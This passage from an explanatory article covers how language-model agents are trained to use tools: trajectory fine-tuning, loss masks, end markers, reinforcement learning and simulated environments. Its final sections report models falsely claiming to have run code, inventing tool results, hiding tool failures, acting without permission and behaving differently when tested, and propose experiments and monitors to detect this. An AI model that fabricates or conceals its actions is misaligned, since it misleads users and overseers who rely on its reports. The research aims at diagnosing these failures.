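Fine-tuning also made GPT-3.5 less sensitive to bad search results. When the tool returned "None" half the time, the prompted agent fell from 31.4% to 20.8% and the fine-tuned one from 39.2% to 33.6%. When half the results came from unrelated searches, the prompted agent fell to 22.6% and the fine-tuned one to 37.2%. Chen, Shu and colleagues think the training trajectories may have helped because they included unhelpful searches and GPT-4's responses to them. The ALFWorld prompts may have lacked such demonstrations.

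Imitating ReAct trajectories did not end repetition. In one published example, the fine-tuned agent made several failed searches of the same kind. An agent also trained on trajectories with written reflections changed its approach and succeeded.

### Fewer basic errors, but mostly on familiar tasks

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at elementary mistakes. They gathered 1,866 trajectories from six kinds of task, including 336 from ALFWorld, mostly with GPT-4 as the agent. They then fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 on a mixture weighted 20% to these trajectories and 80% to ordinary conversations.

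Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 1 of 50 ALFWorld test games, and afterwards it solved 42. The 70-billion-parameter model went from 3 to 43. Both trained models beat GPT-4, which solved 39.

Zeng and colleagues sorted the failed runs on three of the tasks by the first error in each run. Most of the original models' mistakes were elementary, such as invalid actions or repeated text, and these became much less common after training. In one ALFWorld game, the original 70-billion-parameter model repeated an action until it failed, while the trained one changed its action after a failure. In another task, the original model responded to a faulty function call by telling the user to write the function, while the trained model corrected the call.

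Zeng and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 already had most of the ability it needed and that training brought it out. The results on unfamiliar tasks only partly support this. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter model, and a score of 1 is the average of all the models they compared.

| Additional training | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Trajectories only | 1.34 | 0.09 |
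| Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Both | 1.96 | 0.67 |

Training on trajectories alone made the model worse at new tasks than before. When trajectories were mixed with conversations, nearly all of the improvement came from the conversations. Only the 70-billion-parameter model clearly did better on new tasks when trajectories were included, scoring 1.40 with both kinds of data and 0.98 with conversations alone.

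One reason may be that the format is the easiest part of a trajectory to learn. *Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model predicted different parts of its training data. The loss fell to 0.04 on the formatting but was still 0.54 on the content, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 96% and 58%. Further training on such data mostly repeats a format the model has already learned.

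A model that has learned the format too well may use it where it doesn't belong. Chen, Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,845 requests, some of which needed only a plain answer. They counted how often a model instead wrote ReAct labels or phrases such as "I need to call". A score of 100 means it never did. Llama 2 7B scored 78.7 and a version trained with the FireAct method scored 40.4, so the fine-tuning made this error far more common.

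One method rewrote the trajectories as ordinary conversations, kept a small set of examples in the ReAct format, and added examples where the model should not call a tool. The resulting model scored 89.1, compared with 94.2 for GPT-4.

The old failures could also return on new tasks. *AgentRefine* (2025) reports that models tuned on agent data still made severe format errors in unfamiliar environments and often got stuck on one mistake. It attributes these failures to training on too few environments. Its method trains models on trajectories in which an agent makes a mistake, reads the feedback and corrects it.

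### Leaving the tool's text out of the loss

The fine-tuned PaLM models spent part of their training learning to write Wikipedia's replies. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by calculating the loss only on the model's own output. The usual method is a *loss mask*, which gives every token a weight of 0 or 1:

L(θ) = − [ Σ mₜ × log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ] / Σ mₜ

θ stands for the model's parameters, wₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is that token's weight. Training adjusts θ to minimize L. The Marrowford Bridge transcript would have the following weights.

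| Part of the transcript | Writer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Question | User | 0 |
| Thought 1 and Action 1 | Model | 1 |
| Observation 1 | Search tool | 0 |
| Thought 2 and Action 2 | Model | 1 |

The observation stays in the context, so the model still learns to write Thought 2 in response to it. The mask removes only the training signal for predicting the observation itself.

The difference can be large because tool replies are often long and hard to predict. Suppose a transcript has 40 tokens from the model with an average loss of 0.5, and 30 from Wikipedia with an average loss of 2.0. Without a mask, three-quarters of the total loss (60 of 80) would come from Wikipedia's text, which the model should never have to write.

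In reinforcement learning, there is a more basic reason for the mask. A trajectory's probability is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its replies:

P(τ) = Π π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) × Π E(oₜ₊₁ | cₜ, aₜ)

Here τ is the trajectory, π_θ is the model, E is the environment, and cₜ is the context before action aₜ. The aim is to raise the average reward R(τ), so training follows the gradient of that average. Changing θ has no effect on how Wikipedia replies, so the factors for the environment drop out:

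∇ average reward = average of [ R(τ) × Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) ]

Only the model's own tokens appear in the sum. Including the observations would raise their probability after a right answer and lower it after a wrong one, even though the model didn't choose them.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, put the mask directly into the objective of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm:

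J(θ) = average of [ Σ Iₜ × min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ) / Σ Iₜ ]

The mask Iₜ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one. The ratio ρₜ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and Aₜ estimates how much better the outcome was than expected. The clip function limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. With ε at 0.2, the gain stops growing once a helpful token is 20% more likely than before.

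They trained two base models with and without the mask and tested them on seven sets of questions.

| Base model | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3% | 43.1% |

The larger model did better with the mask on all seven sets, but the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with it on two. Jin and colleagues nonetheless describe the benefit as consistent. One of those two sets had only 125 questions, and the difference there was two answers.

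Without the mask, the reward also changed how likely the model was to produce the retrieved text, so training would have made accurate Wikipedia passages less likely whenever the final answer was wrong. Ordinary prediction training would make those passages more likely regardless of the answer. This comparison therefore doesn't show that learning to predict observations is harmful in general.

Other search agents use the same rule. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masks retrieved documents because the model is not supposed to generate them, and *MaskSearch* (2025) masks them in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *R-Search* (2025) also masks the documents but not the evidence that the model writes after reading them. Training can therefore improve how the model selects and summarizes facts, even when its summary repeats much of a document, because the model wrote the summary itself.

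Masking observations out of the training loss neither directly rewards nor penalizes the model for writing them, so a model that learned to predict tool replies in pretraining may still be able to do so. To make the model stop before an observation, training has to give it something else to write after the action.

### Learning to end the turn

In a few-shot ReAct prompt, the most likely text after an action is the observation label. Developers of later models put a special end marker there in the training data and trained the model to produce it, giving the marker a weight of 1 in the training loss and the tool's reply after it a weight of 0. With enough examples, the marker becomes the most likely text instead. In an invented example, a model that would have given "Observation 1:" a probability of 0.94 might give the marker 0.98 after this training.

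OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023, with models fine-tuned for it. A developer describes the available functions, and the model either answers the user or writes a function's name and arguments as JSON. The server returns the call separately from ordinary text. The developer's program then runs the function and sends back the result in a message labeled as the function's output.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has two end markers. An end-of-turn token means the model has finished its reply to the user. An end-of-message token means the model has called a tool, such as its built-in search, and can continue once it receives the result. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025 also have separate tokens for ending a tool call and ending the final answer.

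These markers avoid some of the problems with stop sequences. A reserved token can't appear by accident in a thought, and it doesn't depend on how the model splits a label into tokens. It also determines what the harness does next, which is to run a tool after a call marker or return to the user after an end-of-turn marker.

Training makes the model produce an end marker more reliably, but the harness still has to stop generation when the marker appears. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token after any text, including an end marker. If the server doesn't stop at the marker, it can keep sampling, and the model may go on to write a tool message. The user who accidentally disabled Llama 3's end marker in Ollama had a closely related problem.

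Search-R1 shows the whole arrangement in a simple form. The prompt asks the model to put each search query between two tags, but it includes no worked example of a search. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The model writes until it produces the closing tag of a search or an answer, or ends its text.
2. If it has written a search, the harness retrieves three passages, places them between information tags, and calls the model again.
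3. If it has written an answer, the harness returns it.
4. Otherwise, the harness adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and calls the model again.

The harness allows four of these rounds. The sentence in the last step is in the first person, as though the model had written it. The mask's definition covers two cases, the model's text and retrieved text, and this sentence is neither.

The loop checks for a closing tag, so it works only if the model writes one. A model that skipped the search and wrote its own information block could continue to an answer. Training has to make that less likely, because the stopping rule alone can't prevent it.

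In Gurram's tests, Qwen2.5-14B called tools more often with native function calling than with the ReAct harness. End markers may be part of the reason, although the format changed at the same time.

### Rewarding the outcome of real searches

A model trained by imitation learns from another agent's actions and their results. In reinforcement learning, the model acts for itself and sees what happens. If it searches for a badly chosen title, it gets an unhelpful page and has to continue from there.

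Jin and colleagues trained their models on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For each question, the model wrote thoughts and searches, a retrieval program returned passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model continued until it answered. The reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. They did not reward correct formatting, because the models already followed the format well.

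In the first 100 steps of training, the base model's responses became much shorter as it dropped unnecessary words. After that, it began to search more often, its responses grew longer again, and its reward rose substantially.

The table compares the average results of ways of using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the seven sets of questions. The prompted methods used the instruction-tuned version because Jin and colleagues found that the base model did not follow the instructions.

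| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Prompted to search while reasoning (IRCoT) | 23.9% |
| One search before answering | 30.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without search, from the base model | 27.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with search, from the base model | 43.1% |

The most useful comparison is with reinforcement learning without search, which used the same starting model and training questions; adding search raised the score by 15.5 points. On HotpotQA alone, the search agent scored 43.3%, while PaLM-540B scored 27.4% with a ReAct prompt. The search agent had about a seventieth as many parameters as PaLM-540B, but it had a better search tool and had trained on HotpotQA questions.

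One question was where the singer behind a perfume called *Curious* was born. The model trained without search wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search agent looked up the perfume, found that the singer was Britney Spears, and then found that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It searched for McComb once more before answering. Jin and colleagues interpret this last search as the agent checking its work, but it could equally have been unnecessary, since the previous result already included the city and state.

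In Douglas and colleagues' padlock game, practice corrected the model's confidence but barely improved its success. Practice may have helped more here because a search can reveal the missing fact, whereas the padlock player could not look up the combination.

An exact-match reward treats a correct guess the same as a correct answer found in a source. Training therefore discourages guessing only to the extent that guesses are wrong more often than answers found by searching. For a famous fact such as the tenth Fibonacci number, the model has almost no reason to use the tool.

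An untrained agent may never succeed at a long task and so never receive a reward. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a common solution. Kuaishou first fine-tuned the Qwen3-8B base model on about 2.4 billion tokens of tool-use and coding data. Some of this data paired a failed program and its error message with a stronger model's correction.

The model then trained with reinforcement learning, using simulated tools and real software that ran its code. A whole trajectory earned a reward only if the format was correct and the task was complete. For tasks with a known sequence of calls, the model could also earn a reward for each correct call, which made successes much more frequent.

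### Base and tuned starting points

Jin and colleagues started some runs from base models and others from instruction-tuned versions of the same size. They also compared PPO with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt relative to the average reward of several attempts at the same question.

| Size and algorithm | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3% | 32.5% |
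| 3B, GRPO | 31.2% | 33.6% |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0% | 39.6% |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9% | 43.3% |

The instruction-tuned models started with higher rewards and learned faster than the base models, but both had similar rewards by the end of training. Neither did consistently better on the test questions. At 7 billion parameters, which one did better depended on the training algorithm. GRPO was more likely to become unstable late in training. These results suggest that instruction tuning helps search agents early in training but isn't necessary.

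The gap was harder to close on more complicated tasks. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained both versions of Qwen3-8B the same way, using simulated tools. It tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which has two sets of single-turn tasks and one set of multi-turn tasks.

| Test | Base model, before and after | Tuned model, before and after |
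|---|---|---|
| Single turn, "Non-Live" | 8.38% → 83.92% | 87.77% → 89.65% |
| Single turn, "Live" | 4.74% → 72.54% | 80.31% → 82.16% |
| Multiple turns | 0% → 7.88% | 39.88% → 46.38% |

On single-turn tasks, reinforcement learning brought the base model's performance close to the tuned model's. Some of that improvement probably came from learning the test's function-calling format. After training with either of two other methods that Tang and colleagues compared, the base model scored nearly zero in that format but did much better on the same tasks when a prompt asked for the calls as text.

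The multi-turn result is harder to explain by format alone. After training, the base model could usually write a correct call, but it completed fewer than 8% of the tasks that needed several turns. The tuned model completed almost 40% even before this training. Learning to keep track of a long exchange apparently takes more practice than learning to write a call, at least with this training method.

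Neither study shows how PaLM would have responded to the same training. The Qwen base models are much newer. By the time Alibaba trained them, the web contained many ReAct transcripts and examples of function calls, so the models may have learned more about agents before reinforcement learning began.

### Training a model to write the tool's reply

Tang and colleagues trained their agent on tool replies written by a language model, Qwen3-8B, which also generated the tasks, simulated the user and judged the results. The agent improved even though none of the observations it learned from came from a real tool.

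Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, call a model in this role a *language world model* and define its job as predicting the next observation:

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p_θ(· | d, hₜ, aₜ)

Here d is a description of the environment, hₜ is the history, aₜ is the agent's action, and ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted reply. A few-shot agent makes the same kind of prediction when it keeps generating text after its action, but the system uses the reply differently.

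Suppose a simulated search tool says that Marrowford Bridge opened in 1932. An agent in training searches for the bridge, reads the result and answers 1932. It has chosen the right tool, used the right title and reported the result correctly, so it deserves a reward. The false date does little harm because nobody needs to know when the bridge opened. If a deployed agent makes up the same search result, a user will receive the wrong date along with what looks like evidence for it.

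Tang and colleagues make the same argument, using the example of a tool that reports the weather in Seattle. They argue that the temperature it returns matters less than whether the agent passes the right city and date and reads the reply correctly. They had a stronger model rate 100 simulated trajectories. The tool replies averaged 3.77 out of 5, and the simulated users averaged 4.64.

The simulator also has information the agent lacks, including the user's goal and, when it judges the result, the tool calls the task should require. This helps explain how Qwen3-8B's multi-turn score could rise from 39.88% to 46.38% in an environment run by another copy of Qwen3-8B.

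A simulator needs to match the real tool's behaviour, because an agent may learn to make calls that the simulator accepts but the real tool would reject. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnvFactory* that simulated tools hallucinate and that skills learned with them transfer poorly to real ones. They instead had models write 85 environments as working programs, with databases and tests. Training in these environments raised the scores of Qwen3 models by up to 15% on an earlier version of the Berkeley leaderboard.

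One case in Tang and colleagues' comparison supports this concern. Another method trained Qwen3-8B with tool replies simulated by more advanced models, in environments designed for one benchmark. The model's success on airline tasks rose from 24% to 38%, but its multi-turn score on the Berkeley leaderboard fell from 39.88% to 2%. The narrow range of tasks may have caused more of this drop than the simulated replies did, but the result shows that training in a simulator can make an agent worse on other tasks.

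Long and colleagues tried to make a simulator more reliable without training it. If an agent deletes a file called report.txt, the tool may return nothing, but a later attempt to read the file should produce an error. A model that only continues the transcript can easily lose track of the deletion. Their simulator therefore stores the current state separately, and a harness checks each proposed change before saving it. The simulator can also consult records of the real environment. It labels some of these records as useful only for their format, so that a file from an old session doesn't appear in a new one.

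In *EnvACE*, one model plays both parts during training. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, have it write a tool call, then switch to the role of the environment and write the reply, then continue as the agent:

aₜ ~ π_θ(· | hₜ, ACT)
ôₜ ~ π_θ(· | hₜ, aₜ, REHEARSE)

Both roles have the same parameters and receive the same reward for completing the task. The observations now count towards the training objective. This is consistent with masking retrieved text, because the model wrote the observations but not the retrieved text.

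| Model | Overall score, before → after | Multi-turn score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.41 → 16.77 | 15.75 → 14.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.43 → 27.06 | 37.25 → 29.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.48 → 32.91 | 42.09 → 45.29 |

The overall score averages three benchmarks, and the multi-turn score is one part of the Berkeley leaderboard. Only the largest model improved on both scores. The best comparable 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained in environments built from code, scored 31.92 overall, about a point below EnvACE.

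The reward measures whether the task succeeded, but does not compare the model's invented tool replies with those of a real tool. A model could therefore get a higher reward by inventing replies that make its own task easier, unless the judge noticed. A separate simulator would be less prone to this problem. The lower multi-turn scores of the two smaller models may have other causes, but they are a reason to check how accurate the invented replies are.

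After training, EnvACE can also rehearse before it acts. The model works through a task several times with invented tool replies, assesses each attempt and writes a summary of what it learned. These rehearsals don't affect the outside world. It then does the task once with real tools, guided by the summary. Xu, Yao and colleagues found that a moderate number of rehearsals improved the results.

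## Invented results in models trained to use tools

A model trained to use tools normally ends its turn after a tool call, and the harness supplies the reply. This gives the model less opportunity to invent observations, but it can still give users a false account of what it did. It may make up a result when it has no suitable tool, which is essentially what the early few-shot agents did. It may also claim to have run code it never ran, or leave out that a tool failed. These false claims and omissions appear in the model's report, so a stop sequence can't prevent them.

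### Taking the tool away

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested what models do when the tool they need is missing. They chose 296 tools and used a language model to write requests that depend on them. In one test, the user named a tool that the model didn't have, for example by asking it to find a restaurant's address with "get_restaurant_address". In the other, the model had only one tool, which was irrelevant to the request, such as a calculator when the user asked about the weather. An honest model would reply that it couldn't do the task.

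They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained two versions on tool-use tasks with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, while the other called tools directly. Both were trained with the same data, reward function and settings. A language-model judge then counted how often each version hallucinated a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

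| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase has more to do with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. That may be right, but the version that reasoned also learned far more in training, gaining 0.23 in reward compared with 0.06 for the version without reasoning. A fairer comparison would use an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, when its reward was also about 0.28. If that checkpoint hallucinated about as often as the version without reasoning, the amount of learning would be the better explanation.

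Training the model only on GSM8K, the school math problems, which involve no tools, also raised the rate. So the model can't simply have learned a habit of calling tools from its training data. A general decline in following instructions is also an unlikely explanation, because the version trained to reason about tools scored only 1.4 and 2.6 points lower on two tests of that ability.

After the math training, the model's internal representations of tool requests had changed more than its representations of math problems. Yin and colleagues see this as a possible mechanism. But they compared only those two kinds of input, so representations of requests about history or cooking might have changed just as much.

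Reasoning had a much smaller effect in Qwen3, which lets users switch it on and off. With no tool available, switching it on raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, or four more requests out of 296. A model that reasons can therefore still turn down most requests for a missing tool. With an irrelevant tool available, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%.

These percentages can include calls to a missing tool as well as made-up replies from one, so they are not rates of invented results. A call alone is less serious, because a harness can answer it with an error message and the model can still report the problem. In the no-tool test, the model was also partly doing what the user had asked.

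Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the no-tool hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Yin and colleagues had more success with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. The better response was to use the tool when it was available and to say so when it was missing. This training lowered the rate to 55.8%, but it also lowered the reward on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. The model was still both better at tool tasks and more likely to hallucinate a tool than it had been before reinforcement learning.

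### Claims about work that never happened

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published its tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no code tool in these conversations but often claimed to have run Python. When users questioned this, it invented more details to support the claim. In one case, it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

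OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and the released model can run Python and search the web while it reasons. When the model had those tools, its claims to have run code would often have been true. It may have kept making such claims when it had no tools.

When an early ReAct agent invented an observation, it wrote a search command and then the reply itself, so both were in the transcript. In Transluce's tests, o3 described an action it had never taken. A developer could catch this by checking the harness's log for a matching call, but a user who sees only the answer has no log to check.

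Halstead and Westover describe a related case in which they asked o3-mini to factor seven-digit numbers, including 6,340,427, which equals 1,861 × 3,407. In the published summary of its reasoning, the model reached an answer by rough checks, recognised that it had skipped steps against its instructions, and decided to tell the user that it had not. They chose this example because it was so blatant, but with the same prompt the model often assured the user that it had skipped nothing, and it consistently failed to find any factors. One line of the prompt mentioned testing a prime number, which could have suggested the wrong answer, but removing that line made no significant difference.

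OpenAI has included tests for deceptive behaviour in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, since GPT-5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added a test called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", for a behaviour it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Judging by the name, the model made a real tool call but used it to get around a requirement to cite sources, so a check that only looked for missing calls would not catch it.

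Newer models haven't improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding-agent tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But later in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

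Besides the false reports, OpenAI was concerned that the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Neither article gives a failure rate, so it's hard to judge how much worse the model was.

### Leaving out that a tool failed

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made every tool call fail. Their main tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to look up values such as a bank balance in fictional company systems. The harness forced the model to make a call, then returned data the model couldn't use. If the model tried again, it got the same reply.

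A response counted as dishonest if the model gave a value without a warning, or refused for a false reason, such as not being allowed to access account balances. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's reply, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest.

| Tool's reply | Status in the reply | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |
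| Cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Requested field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Value outdated or unavailable | ok | 18.6% |
| Value garbled | ok | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate of invented results depends almost entirely on whether the tool signals its failure. An error status probably helps a lot, but the replies also differed in content. Gemini was fairly honest about truncated replies, even though their status was "ok". It did worst when other text appeared in place of the value.

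The 14.1% covers both dishonest answers that contained an invented result and those that passed on garbled tool output as if it were real. For example, if the tool returned "#Zx!!" and the model told the user that the balance was #Zx!!, that counted as a fabrication. A user would probably notice that problem, whereas a made-up balance of $4,182.30 looks normal.

The best fix was an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before the answer, with an explanation of when to choose FAILED. This reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the reply, without giving it a set way to report failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed.

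The status line also reduced dishonest responses with prompts from existing frameworks, though less completely. With the CrewAI prompt, they fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas held back for testing. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. Developers would therefore need to check that the line doesn't make a model reject good data.

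Real tasks give an agent more chances to recover. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduced faults into 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs, the four agents recovered and got the right answer in 19% to 68% of cases, and confidently gave a wrong answer in 6% to 26%. Faults that returned partial data caused wrong answers most often, in up to 38% of runs, while denials of access more often led to an honest report of failure.

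Kaynar and colleagues define a fabrication as any wrong answer stated as fact. This would include a sales total that an agent reported after adding up only half of the table, even if the agent hadn't detected that the rest was missing. Their remedy is a monitor that compares the agent's work with the tools' output and flags errors for the agent to correct. It reduced fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3%.

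According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit "known obstacles" when reporting their work. If the models had detected these obstacles, the omissions differ from Gemini's mistakes with garbled values, where the model had to infer that something had failed.

### Comparing the explanations

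The habit of continuing text, learned in pretraining, could explain some of these results. After a tool reply marked "ok", the next message in a conversation usually gives the user an answer, and after an error it usually mentions the error. Gemini's behaviour fits this pattern well. But if this habit were the only cause, further training should weaken the behaviour or leave it unchanged, and in Yin and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the no-tool rate from 34.8% to 90.2%. Pretraining may give a model the ability to write a convincing tool result, but something in the later training made the model more likely to proceed without the tool.

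That could be the reward. Search-R1's reward, for example, depended only on the final answer, and a reward like that gives a model nothing for admitting that it can't run the code it needs. Any guess is then worth trying. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1, an admission earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A guess with a chance g of being right then pays only when

g − c(1 − g) > 0, which means g > c / (1 + c)

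With a penalty of c = 1, the model should guess only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and with c = 3, more than 75%. But a correct guess still earns the full reward even if the model falsely claims to have run code to get it. To prevent this, the grader has to compare the claim with the log of tool calls.

The math training fits this explanation. Every GSM8K problem can be solved, so a model trained on them is never rewarded for saying that it can't solve one. But the version trained to call tools directly had the same reward function as the one trained to reason, and its hallucination rate rose far less. Either reasoning also raises the rate, or that version hadn't learned enough for the reward to have its full effect.

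Reasoning can also make reports more accurate. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrications rose by 8.3 percentage points when they removed their agents' reasoning. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yin and colleagues' result, since the two studies count different mistakes. Reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that a table is incomplete, but rewarding it for finishing tasks could still teach it to continue when a tool is missing.

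Missing memory could explain a narrower set of cases, namely some of the invented defences. Transluce pointed out that o3 did not have access to its reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had obtained a number, the model had its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, so it may have written the most plausible method. Missing memory can't explain a false claim in the first answer, or the o3-mini example, where the skipped steps and the decision to deny them appeared in the same summary.

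Sometimes the harness is clearly at fault. Gurram's harness accepted final answers without running the actions that came before them, and a tool that marks an empty reply "ok" also misleads the model. But a faulty harness can't explain why one version of a model makes more false reports than another under the same conditions.

The training reward seems to best explain why models claim to have done work they never did, while unclear failure signals probably explain more of the errors that follow a bad tool reply. The evidence for the reward explanation is still indirect, because Yin and colleagues changed the training tasks and the reasoning format but did not test a reward for honest reports.

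### Tests that could separate the causes

Researchers could test each explanation by changing one thing at a time.

| Experiment | Explanation tested | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Compare checkpoints from the base model to the end of reinforcement learning | Leftover text continuation | False reports become rarer or stay equally common |
| Train two copies, and for one of them also check reports against the log | Reward for answers that look complete | The copy with checked reports makes fewer false claims |
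| Keep or delete earlier reasoning, then ask how the model got its answer | Missing memory | Accounts are more accurate when the reasoning is kept |
| Return the same unusable data with the status "ok" or "error" | Unclear signals from the harness | False answers become much rarer with "error" |

Removing a tool would be more informative if researchers also varied the interface. They could give a model the same tasks with a working tool, a broken one and none, first through native function calling and then through a text format like ReAct's. If false reports appeared only with the text format, the harness would be the likely cause, but if they were equally common with both, the model's training would be more likely.

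All of these experiments should separately count invented tool replies, false claims about actions and unreported failures, because training could easily reduce one and increase another. For example, a model that has learned to stop after every call might never write a tool's reply but still leave failures out of its final report.

The model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal false reports. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, so its reports could be more careful in a test than in ordinary use.

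Logs from ordinary tasks would avoid much of this problem. If a model reports that it ran a program's tests, the log will show whether it did. Omissions take more judgement, because most long tasks include failed commands that the model later fixes and need not mention. A reviewer would have to decide which failures affected the result before checking whether the model reported them.
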